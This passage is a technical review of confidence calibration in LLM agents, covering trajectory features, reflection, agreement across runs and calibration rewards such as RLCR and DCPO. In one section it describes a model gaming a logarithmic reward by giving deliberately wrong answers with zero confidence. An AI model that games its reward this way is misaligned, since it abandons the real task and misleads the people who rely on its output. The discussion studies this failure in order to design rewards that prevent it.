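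Using one formula for all tasks also means assuming that the agent is equally miscalibrated on all of them. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) instead fits a separate formula to each cluster of similar cases. Separate formulas can improve the ranking across clusters because they account for each cluster's success rate, but they leave the ranking within a cluster unchanged. Each formula is also fitted to less data. Even with 100 independent runs and a 30% success rate, the margin of error on the success rate alone is about 9 percentage points.

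### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens throughout the run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), is the one that Mammen and colleagues compared with their probe. It summarizes a finished run in 48 features from four families:

- 19 dynamics features describe how the probabilities change from step to step, such as the average change and the largest jump.
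- 14 position features describe the first and last steps.
- 10 stability features describe how much the probabilities vary among the tokens within a step.
- 5 structure features describe the number of steps and the tokens per step.

A logistic model like the probe's then combines the weighted features into a success estimate. This works like Platt scaling with 48 inputs, so it can give different estimates to two runs with the same stated confidence. The "reduced" version adds a penalty that sets many weights to zero. It kept an average of 5 features on one benchmark and 23 on another. With only 100 to 400 labelled runs, the small model had lower and steadier errors than neural networks did.

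The tests covered eight benchmarks. Three contain factual questions, four contain maths or expert questions, and GAIA contains tasks that need planning and several tools. The agents wrote Python code and could search the web. This table shows results for GPT-4.1 on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

| Benchmark | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
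| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Last-step token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | HTC, reduced | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Last-step token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | HTC, reduced | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
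| | Last-step token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | HTC, reduced | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

HTC's largest gain in ECE, on HLE, is the least impressive. The reported scores imply that the agent got about 10% of those questions right. Temperature scaling can't lower an estimate that starts above 50% to below 50%, so its estimates stayed at least 40 points too high. A constant estimate of 10% would have matched HTC's Brier score of about 0.09. The gains in AUROC on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the features add information, because no rescaling of the stated numbers could have produced them.

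Pooling runs from seven benchmarks raised HTC's AUROC to 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. Some of the increase probably comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, since the five structure features alone reached 0.783. The study used only one run per task, so it can't show whether HTC would pick the better of two attempts at the same task.

Independent tests by Mammen and colleagues on small coding models support HTC. Its Brier score was better than that of a constant base-rate estimate in eight of nine settings. The exception was one model on 200 Bash tasks.

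### How far it transfers

An HTC model fitted to SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as a model fitted to HotpotQA. Its AUROC was 0.732 compared with 0.729, and its ECE was 0.070 compared with 0.082. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a model fitted to GPQA, and its AUROC fell from 0.706 to 0.629.

A model fitted to MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, failed on HLE in a way that was easier to fix. Its AUROC was 0.645, almost the same as the 0.644 from fitting on HLE, but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Because the level of its estimates was off but their ranking was no worse, refitting two constants on some labelled HLE runs would probably have removed most of the calibration error.

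Zhang, Xiong and Wu also fitted one general model to seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA. The general model had a better ECE than a model fitted to GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the general model's estimates were barely informative on GAIA.

### Feeding the agent's doubts back to it

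Agentic Uncertainty Quantification (AUQ), which Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, changes the run as well as the estimate. At each step:

1. The agent writes its next action, its confidence and an explanation of its doubts.
2. If its confidence is at or above a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, it takes the action.
3. If its confidence is lower, it reconsiders in three parallel attempts, each with an instruction to address the doubts it has just written down.
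4. It groups equivalent actions and picks the group with the highest total confidence. Two attempts that choose "open the drawer" at 0.8 and 0.7 beat one that chooses "go to the desk" at 0.95.
5. The chosen action, confidence and explanation stay in its context for later steps.

The researchers tested the two parts separately on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 WebShop tasks. The ECE figures use the last estimate of each run.

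| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld ECE | WebShop success | WebShop ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent | 63.6% | 0.306 | 29.3% | 0.335 |
| Doubts kept in context | 65.7% | 0.109 | 31.4% | 0.185 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 38.6% | 0.209 |
| Both (AUQ) | 74.3% | 0.174 | 42.9% | 0.188 |
| Vote among six samples per step | 69.5% | 0.185 | 37.1% | 0.225 |

Keeping the doubts in context improved calibration the most. On ALFWorld it cut ECE by 20 points while success rose by only 2 points, so the agent must have become more cautious. Reflection raised the success rate the most. Part of the full method's reduction in ECE comes from succeeding more often, because an agent that states the same confidence becomes less overconfident as its success rate rises.

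AUQ solved 20 ALFWorld tasks that the basic agent failed, and failed 5 that the basic agent solved. Chance would rarely produce a split this uneven. AUQ solved only about 7 more tasks than voting did, a difference that could be due to chance.

The estimates still need rescaling. On ALFWorld, the last estimates had an AUROC of 0.968 but a Brier score of 0.218, worse than the 0.19 from always stating the success rate. Platt scaling should help a great deal because the estimates already separate successful runs from failed ones so well. That separation may be partly due to timing, since failed runs often continue to the 50-step limit, where an agent has good reason to doubt that it will finish.

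Reflection can also make an agent more confident in a wrong plan. After reflection, confidence often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs started with higher confidence. In the worst cases, which the researchers call "delusional confirmation", the agent starts out unsure, invents a plausible justification and becomes confident in it. Reflection can also make the agent doubt a correct judgment. In one run, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk, but on reflection it wondered whether the pen was a pencil, went to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

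The confidence threshold determines how often the agent reflects, and therefore how much extra computation AUQ uses. In a separate ALFWorld test with the full history in context, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.9 increased the share of steps with reflection from 36% to 77%. Success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%, or six more tasks out of 140. An agent that always states 95% confidence would never reflect at either setting, so AUQ depends on the agent expressing some doubt.

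### Agreement among repeated runs

Running an agent several times gives an estimate of its success that doesn't depend on its stated confidence. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models use search tools to answer 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each. Agreement here is the share of a question's ten runs that give the most common answer.

The best consistency measure for each model predicted whether the model's most common answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. On 100 of the questions, consistency over five runs predicted errors better than stated confidence did for all three models compared. For GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.73 for consistency and 0.55 for stated confidence.

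Raw agreement isn't a calibrated probability. Its ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.17, so it also benefits from a fitted correction.

A simple rule that needs only three runs accepts an answer only if all three agree. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, this rule accepted answers to 54% to 62% of the questions, with an accuracy of 87% or 88%, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs. For Gemini, it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. The best warning sign for Gemini was the number of different action sequences it used, which suggests that it often reached the same wrong answer through different actions.

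The method costs three times as much as a single run. Mehta puts the total at $0.03 to $0.15 per question, but a long coding task would cost far more. If the runs send emails or place orders, someone also has to repeat them in a sandbox.

Comparing an agent's runs cannot reveal an error that they all share. If an agent misreads a request the same way nine times out of ten, most of its runs will agree on a wrong answer, and further runs will not expose the mistake. In Mehta's experiment, agents behaved consistently but gave a wrong majority answer on 5.5% to 10% of questions. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Some of these answers were wrongly marked incorrect, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", but most of those checked were real mistakes. Checking for agreement may therefore miss a larger share of failures in more consistent models.

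### What should count as agreement

Agents that take actions don't always produce an answer to compare across runs, but their tool calls can be compared instead. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found, in 1,140 runs on 19 tasks, that choosing the same tools in the same order predicted success, while variation in the tools' arguments did not. This may not hold where an argument decides the outcome, such as when two runs use the same tool to refund different customers.

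*GraphACM* (2026) uses graphs to measure how consistent an agent's actions are. Its measure reached an average AUROC of 0.811 on ALFWorld, AppWorld and WebShop, compared with 0.729 for an existing consistency measure. The agents' actions were also highly consistent on some tasks that they never solved.

When most runs fail, agreement between runs can rank failures above successes. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* used a second model to judge whether three extra runs reached the same outcome as the first. For gpt-4o-mini on telecom support tasks, where 11% of runs succeeded, this measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.342, because the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures.

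In the same comparison, extra runs generally don't seem worth the added computation. Across five models and four sets of tasks, agreement between actions had an average AUROC of 0.705, using the best measure in each case. Asking the model to assess its finished run averaged 0.691 on the same basis and needed one extra call instead of three extra runs. Mehta, however, found that stated confidence was close to useless, so the better choice seems to depend on the model and the task.

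### Choosing by what is available

| Method | Labelled past runs | Token probabilities | Extra work per task | Can it improve the ranking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platt scaling | Needed, preferably 100 or more | Not needed | None | No |
| HTC | Needed, 100 to 400 in the tests | Needed | Almost none | Yes |
| AUQ | Useful for choosing the threshold | Not needed | Reflection on a third or more of the steps | Yes, and it changes the result |
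| Agreement | Needed only to calibrate it | Not needed | At least two more runs | Yes, except for shared errors |

Anyone with a log of outcomes can start with Platt scaling, since it takes almost no computation and also works on the output of the other three methods. HTC is the natural next step when the model's token probabilities are available, which they aren't for many hosted models. Without a log, agreement and AUQ can still help users decide which work to trust or reconsider, but checking whether their estimates are calibrated requires some known outcomes.

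Combining methods doesn't always help. When Mehta fitted a logistic regression to both agreement and stated confidence, the combination predicted failures slightly less well than agreement alone for all three models. An extra signal should therefore be kept only if it improves predictions on tasks not used for fitting.

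## Why rewarding only the outcome can make models overconfident

One likely cause of agents' overconfidence is how the underlying model was trained. Outcome-based reward gives 1 for a right result and 0 for everything else, so an agent that admits it can't fix a bug gets the same reward as one that submits a broken patch.

### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading only for right answers rewards guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or doesn't.

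They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model the value of t. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right loses an average of 1 point.

Changing the reward changes how often models guess. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose by about 18 points on PopQA, to 40.2%, and by 11.5 points on GPQA, to 60.9%, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning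 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly shifts the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

This argument explains guessing better than it explains overstated confidence. A model could guess every time and still honestly report 20% confidence, because outcome-based reward doesn't depend on the confidence it states. Something else must therefore raise stated confidence or keep it high.

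### Confidence before and after training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems with its reasoning mode off, rewarding only correct answers. The model's average confidence on AIME24, a set of competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also report a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 in positive calibration error, which is ECE restricted to groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. The paper attributes these error figures to AIME24, but they match its averages over five maths benchmarks.

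Confidence in these results means token probability, which isn't a stated success estimate. Ma and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence, and the results were different:

| Confidence | Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| | ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| | Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |
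| Stated | Accuracy | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| | ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| | Positive calibration error | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| | AUROC | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Stated confidence moved closer to actual accuracy on average, and both of its calibration errors fell, because accuracy rose by 11 points. But AUROC fell almost to chance, so stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

For token probability, the positive calibration error after training is larger than the ECE. This is impossible under the published formula, so the researchers presumably averaged over only the overconfident groups. If so, the error in those groups grew while the error over all answers shrank. The same happened when they trained the model to write programs. On LiveCodeBench v5, ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.393, while positive calibration error rose from 0.478 to 0.522.

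### Does the reward force the model to settle on one answer?

Ma and colleagues offer two propositions to explain overconfidence. One is that any policy that maximizes accuracy gives all its probability to a single correct response, unless training also encourages varied output.

The paper's claim isn't true as stated, because a model can earn the full reward without always giving the same response. If patches A and B both fix a bug, a model that alternates between them earns as much as one that always writes A. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, any mixture of correct responses is optimal. The proof singles out one-response policies only because they are the corners of the set of possible policies.

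To explain a collapse onto one answer, one also has to look at how training moves the probabilities. In a simple model where a policy chooses among fixed responses, the gradient for response i's logit, the score that determines its probability, is

π_i · (r_i − J)

where π_i is the response's current probability, r_i is its reward and J is the average reward. Suppose the model writes patch A 60% of the time, patch B 10% of the time and a broken patch 30% of the time. J is 0.7, so the gradient is 0.18 for A, 0.03 for B and −0.21 for the broken patch. After one step of size 1, A has a probability of 67%, the broken patch has 23%, and B has slipped to 9.7% even though it always works. Common correct answers therefore gain on rare ones. But every gradient becomes zero once all the responses are correct, so this process sharpens the distribution without necessarily reducing it to one answer.

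Even a complete collapse does no harm on a question where the one remaining answer is right, since full confidence is then justified, but it does harm if the model becomes just as certain on questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that this happens because a small change to a question can change the correct answer while barely changing the model's probabilities. They don't prove how widespread the effect is. If they are right, overconfidence should appear mainly on problems that training hasn't taught the model to solve.

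### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

The other proposition is that, for an overconfident model, the gradient that raises accuracy points against the gradient that improves calibration. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, let φ be the model's confidence in the response, and let ℓ be a penalty for the gap between average confidence c and accuracy. The inner product of the two gradients is

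−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ)

The derivative is positive when the model is overconfident. If correct responses also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the product is negative. Making correct responses more common then also makes high confidence more common.

The assumption of positive covariance is weakest where the problem is worst. After GRPO, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.532, and on one benchmark it was 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. With no relation between confidence and correctness, the conflict disappears. (These AUROCs mix different questions, while the proposition concerns responses to one question, so this is only a rough test.)

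A bigger problem is that the proof assumes accuracy stays fixed while calibration improves, but training raises accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with 90% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 84%, so it is overconfident by 44 points. If training makes it right 50% of the time and those two confidence levels stay the same, its average confidence rises to 85% and its overconfidence falls to 35 points.

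This holds generally in the proposition's setting. If the accuracy is p, a small training step raises it in proportion to p(1 − p), and raises average confidence by that amount times the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. That difference can't exceed 1, so average confidence never rises faster than accuracy. The conflict matters when one shared reward has to improve both correctness and calibration, which is why Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, separates them. The conflict doesn't explain why training on correctness alone would make a model more overconfident.

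### Training can't select what the model never produces

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, so the content of those samples also matters. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice and content-moderation questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision. They sampled 64 responses per question before any training, and 94.6% to 99.9% of these had a decision-token probability above 0.99, so training had almost no calibrated responses to reinforce.

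To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to the opposite decision on another question. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the model was again almost certain of its decision. The final token therefore mostly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning.

This diagnosis is only part of the explanation. Even if the model did produce calibrated responses, an outcome-based reward would not score them any higher. The shortage of such responses matters more when the reward scores confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues also found much better calibration after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the correct decisions directly. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.299 before training, 0.244 after GRPO and 0.074 after supervised fine-tuning. But the supervised models answered without reasoning first, so the comparison changes both the training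 method and whether the model reasons.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar shortage of low values in stated confidence. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. Even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. The gradient formula above shows why this is hard to change. If a model states 0.3 in only 1% of its responses, the gradient for that value is at most a hundredth of the difference in reward between the best and worst values. Training therefore barely changes how often the model states 0.3, even when the reward favours it.

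The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), models learned to predict the probability of chance events under a logarithmic score, which is highest on average when the predicted probability matches the true one. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. The researchers traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of sampled answers.

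Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's predictions are all close to 70%. When the event happens, the score pushes predictions up with a strength of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, and when it doesn't, the score pushes them down with a strength of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33. These pushes balance on average, because 0.7 × 1.43 = 0.3 × 3.33. But the spread of scores within the group grows in proportion to the push, so dividing the scores by their spread makes both pushes equally strong. Since the upward push comes 70% of the time, the predictions then drift towards certainty. In this experiment, all the predictions in a group share one outcome, whereas each of an agent's runs has its own, so the bias may not take the same form for agents.

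### Better on the trained tasks, worse elsewhere

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of stated confidence before and after outcome-only training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA that sometimes left out the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table shows their results alongside those of Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues. Its last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. Average confidence can't exceed this sum, and should be close to it for models that are nearly always overconfident.

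| Study | Tasks | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA (trained) | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| | Six other question sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Maths (trained) | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 94% → 96% |
| | Eight other question sets | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 92% → 95% |
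| Ma and colleagues | Maths (trained) | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 90% → 95% |

Confidence seems to have risen by a few points on all tasks. On the kind of task used for training, accuracy rose more than confidence, so ECE fell. On other tasks, accuracy hardly changed or fell, and ECE rose. Someone who checks calibration only on the training tasks could conclude that outcome-only training had improved it.

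The model trained on HotpotQA apparently stated 100% confidence almost every time, since its ECE equals its share of wrong answers and its AUROC is 0.50, down from 0.54 before training. Damani and colleagues asked for its confidence only when they tested it, so training never directly rewarded or penalized its stated confidence. The change must be a side effect of learning to answer.

Calibration on new tasks doesn't always get worse. Yaldiz and colleagues measured ECE before and after GRPO for three models on four datasets, and it fell in all twelve cases. Two of the datasets were new to the models, but they closely resembled the training data, and accuracy on them also rose.

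### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Many models also learn to reason at length through outcome-based reward. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that such reasoning helps models express their confidence more accurately. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary versions of the same models on six question sets. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published results for one of the six, Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to those for another, QwQ, which looks like a mistake. Without Qwen3, the reasoning models still did better in 27 of 30.

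On a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its ordinary counterpart (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). It also answered fewer questions correctly (57.0% against 64.0%), so higher accuracy doesn't explain the advantage.

Yoon and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning itself was responsible. They cut it off at successive points and asked each time for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned further, but the ordinary models' did not. They also edited one model's reasoning to remove alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that led to its answer. The model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing the part where it explicitly assessed its confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Finally, they showed ordinary models three examples of slow reasoning, which cut GLM-4's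 ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029 without any training.

These findings are compatible with outcome-based reward harming calibration. They show that considering alternatives before answering improves the estimate, while the comparisons above concern how reward changes the model. One of the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so its results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

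*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same reasoning model with the same ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and found the opposite result. On the factual questions that both attempted, the reasoning model's ECE was 0.640 and the ordinary model's was 0.591. The most likely explanation is that these questions were harder. Both models got about 17% of them right, compared with about 72% of the TriviaQA questions used by Yoon and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues also found that R1-Distill rarely states a confidence below 55%, which harms calibration much more on hard questions than on easy ones. Their prompt also told the model to assess its confidence before giving a number, which may have improved its calibration.

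In that test, the ordinary model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while R1-Distill left only 76. A version trained with reinforcement learning left 63 unanswered and had an ECE of 0.600. Training on a reasoning model's outputs therefore removed most of the abstentions, without any outcome-based reward in that training step.

Among the largest models Tu and colleagues tested, the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. Its ECE on shared questions was 0.317, compared with 0.496 for V3, even though it left fewer questions unanswered (81, compared with 480). Its accuracy was only 7 points higher, which is too little to explain the whole drop in ECE, so R1 must also have been less confident. R1's training included other stages besides outcome-based reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this pair which part of the training helped.

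Reasoning also doesn't fully undo the effect of the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked their outcome-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other question sets.

### Evidence from agents

Direct evidence about agents is limited. The same incentive applies to them, but almost all the measurements above come from single answers, and the models in Ma and colleagues' tests wrote their programs in one turn, without tools.

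The closest evidence comes from a pilot study by Xuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made a search agent more confident in wrong answers but made a Python agent less confident in them. If this holds more widely, the feedback an agent gets from its tools may affect its confidence as much as the reward does. In Barkan and colleagues' coding runs, reasoning models judged their progress no better than other models did, but the two groups differed in much more than their training.

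Some of the strongest models of autumn 2026 rarely guess when they lack an answer, so companies' current training methods don't inevitably lead to frequent guessing. This evidence is only indirect, because without details of the training, nobody outside the companies can say why these models rarely guess.

A direct test would be to save copies of one agent before, during and after outcome-only training, and ask each copy to estimate its chance of success before and after each run. Half the tasks should resemble the training tasks and half should not. If the results from question answering also hold for agents, the average estimate will rise on both halves, while the success rate will rise mainly on the tasks that resemble training. Running each task several times would also show whether training makes the agent worse at distinguishing its successful runs from its failed ones.

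## Training agents to state calibrated success estimates

An outcome-only reward doesn't depend on the confidence an agent states, so the obvious remedy is to make part of the reward depend on it. The difficulty is doing this without letting the agent get a higher reward by doing worse work.

### A reward that favours honesty

In July 2025 Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

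R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual outcome-based reward and the second is the Brier score.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that states 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, which averages −0.27. A model that states 0.3 receives 0.51 if the answer is right and −0.09 if it is wrong, which averages 0.09. With outcome-only reward, both models would average 0.3.

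If the true chance is p, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated chance of success, q, equals its actual chance, p. An honest model's expected reward is therefore p², which rises with p, so the model is still rewarded for improving its answers. Raising the chance of a right answer from 30% to 50% raises the expected reward for an honest model from 0.09 to 0.25.

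### Why the logarithmic score fails

Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if they are bounded and correctness has enough weight. The logarithmic score is proper but unbounded. With it, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), so an honest model earns on average

p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is 0 at p = 0 and about −0.30 at p = 0.2, so a model whose best answer has a 20% chance of being correct does better to give an answer that is surely wrong and state zero confidence. The same holds for any chance below about 65%. Giving correctness five times the weight lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

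In a toy experiment, a model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it had perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. Under the Brier score, it got 34.4% right with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

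On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score caused no such collapse. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, and nothing in the HotpotQA prompt suggested giving a deliberately wrong answer.

### What RLCR achieves

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and the altered HotpotQA questions described in the previous section. The comparison included a classifier of the same size that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the outcome-trained model's answers were right.

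| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Outcome only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's main result is a fall in ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, but always stating the model's base rate of success would also bring ECE close to zero. That constant estimate would have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's score of 0.21 is only a little better. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned something about which of its answers are correct. RLCR's lead over the classifier is largest on the question sets that neither had trained on.

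On maths problems, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy (from 72.9% to 72.7%). The classifier also had an ECE of 0.10 but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

The gains also depend on the starting model. For OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but for Qwen3-8B it fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, and a smaller part from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose to 0.09 and its output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Someone who needs estimates that use less compute could accept the higher calibration error.

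### Why accuracy can fall on hard tasks

RLCR's theorem shows which behaviour earns the highest reward, but not that training will produce it. A model that states zero confidence earns 0 for a wrong answer and 1 − 1 = 0 for a right one. If it has learned to state zero on hard questions, the reward gives it no incentive to get them right.

Even when a model honestly reports its chance of success, RLCR gives it less incentive to improve on tasks it usually fails than on tasks it usually completes. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 to the expected RLCR reward, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18. An outcome-only reward would increase by 0.10 in both cases.

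Results from Ma and colleagues fit this reasoning. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on maths with RLCR and another with outcome-only reward, and had both models state their confidence. The RLCR model's accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher on the three easier test sets and 4 and 7 points lower on the two AIME competitions, where the outcome-only model got only 28% and 40% right. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the losses amount to one or two problems each, but they occur where the formula predicts them.

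### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues, removes the conflict by rewarding the answer and the confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then a marker and its confidence. Training computes two advantages, each relative to the group of eight attempts. The correctness advantage applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration advantage only to the confidence tokens. The model is therefore no longer rewarded for writing an answer that is sure to be wrong so that it can correctly predict the failure. The two rewards still update the same weights, so the separation isn't complete.

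The confidence reward is

−|q − target|, where target = ½ · (group's accuracy) + ½ · (this attempt's correctness)

If two of the eight attempts are right, the group's accuracy is 0.25, so the target is 0.625 for the two right attempts and 0.125 for the six wrong ones. The group's accuracy is a steadier signal than a single 0 or 1, and averaging it with each attempt's own result still separates right attempts from wrong ones.

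| Training (Qwen3-8B) | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Code accuracy | Code ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 51.4% | 0.287 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% | 0.186 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% | 0.175 |

These are averages over five sets of maths problems and three of programming problems. DCPO is only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, and its main advantage is in accuracy. RLCR loses 1 point of maths accuracy in this comparison, or 4 points when measured against the outcome-only model's higher score in the token-probability test described earlier.

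The proof that DCPO leads to honest confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but its reward uses absolute error, which isn't one. Absolute error is smallest, on average, when the model states the median target rather than the mean. In the example above, a model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would do best to state 0.125, half its true chance of being right. With squared error, the best answer would be 0.25. This bias towards low numbers doesn't appear in the results, where almost all of DCPO's remaining error is overconfidence, but someone building on the method could in principle use squared error without any disadvantage.

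*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps a single reward but scores the confidence against the group's accuracy alone. A model that reports its confidence accurately is then not penalized for being unsure, so it receives about p instead of p², which restores the full incentive to solve hard questions. However, every attempt at a question has the same target, so the reward can't teach a model which of its attempts worked.

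Standard metrics can easily hide that limitation. A group-only version of DCPO had an AUROC of 0.85 on one AIME set and 0.84 on the other, although its training never distinguished between attempts at the same problem. These scores pool attempts across problems, so a model can reach them by estimating only how hard each problem is. The full method's scores of 0.91 and 0.95 probably also depend largely on estimating problem difficulty.

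### Giving the training something to reinforce

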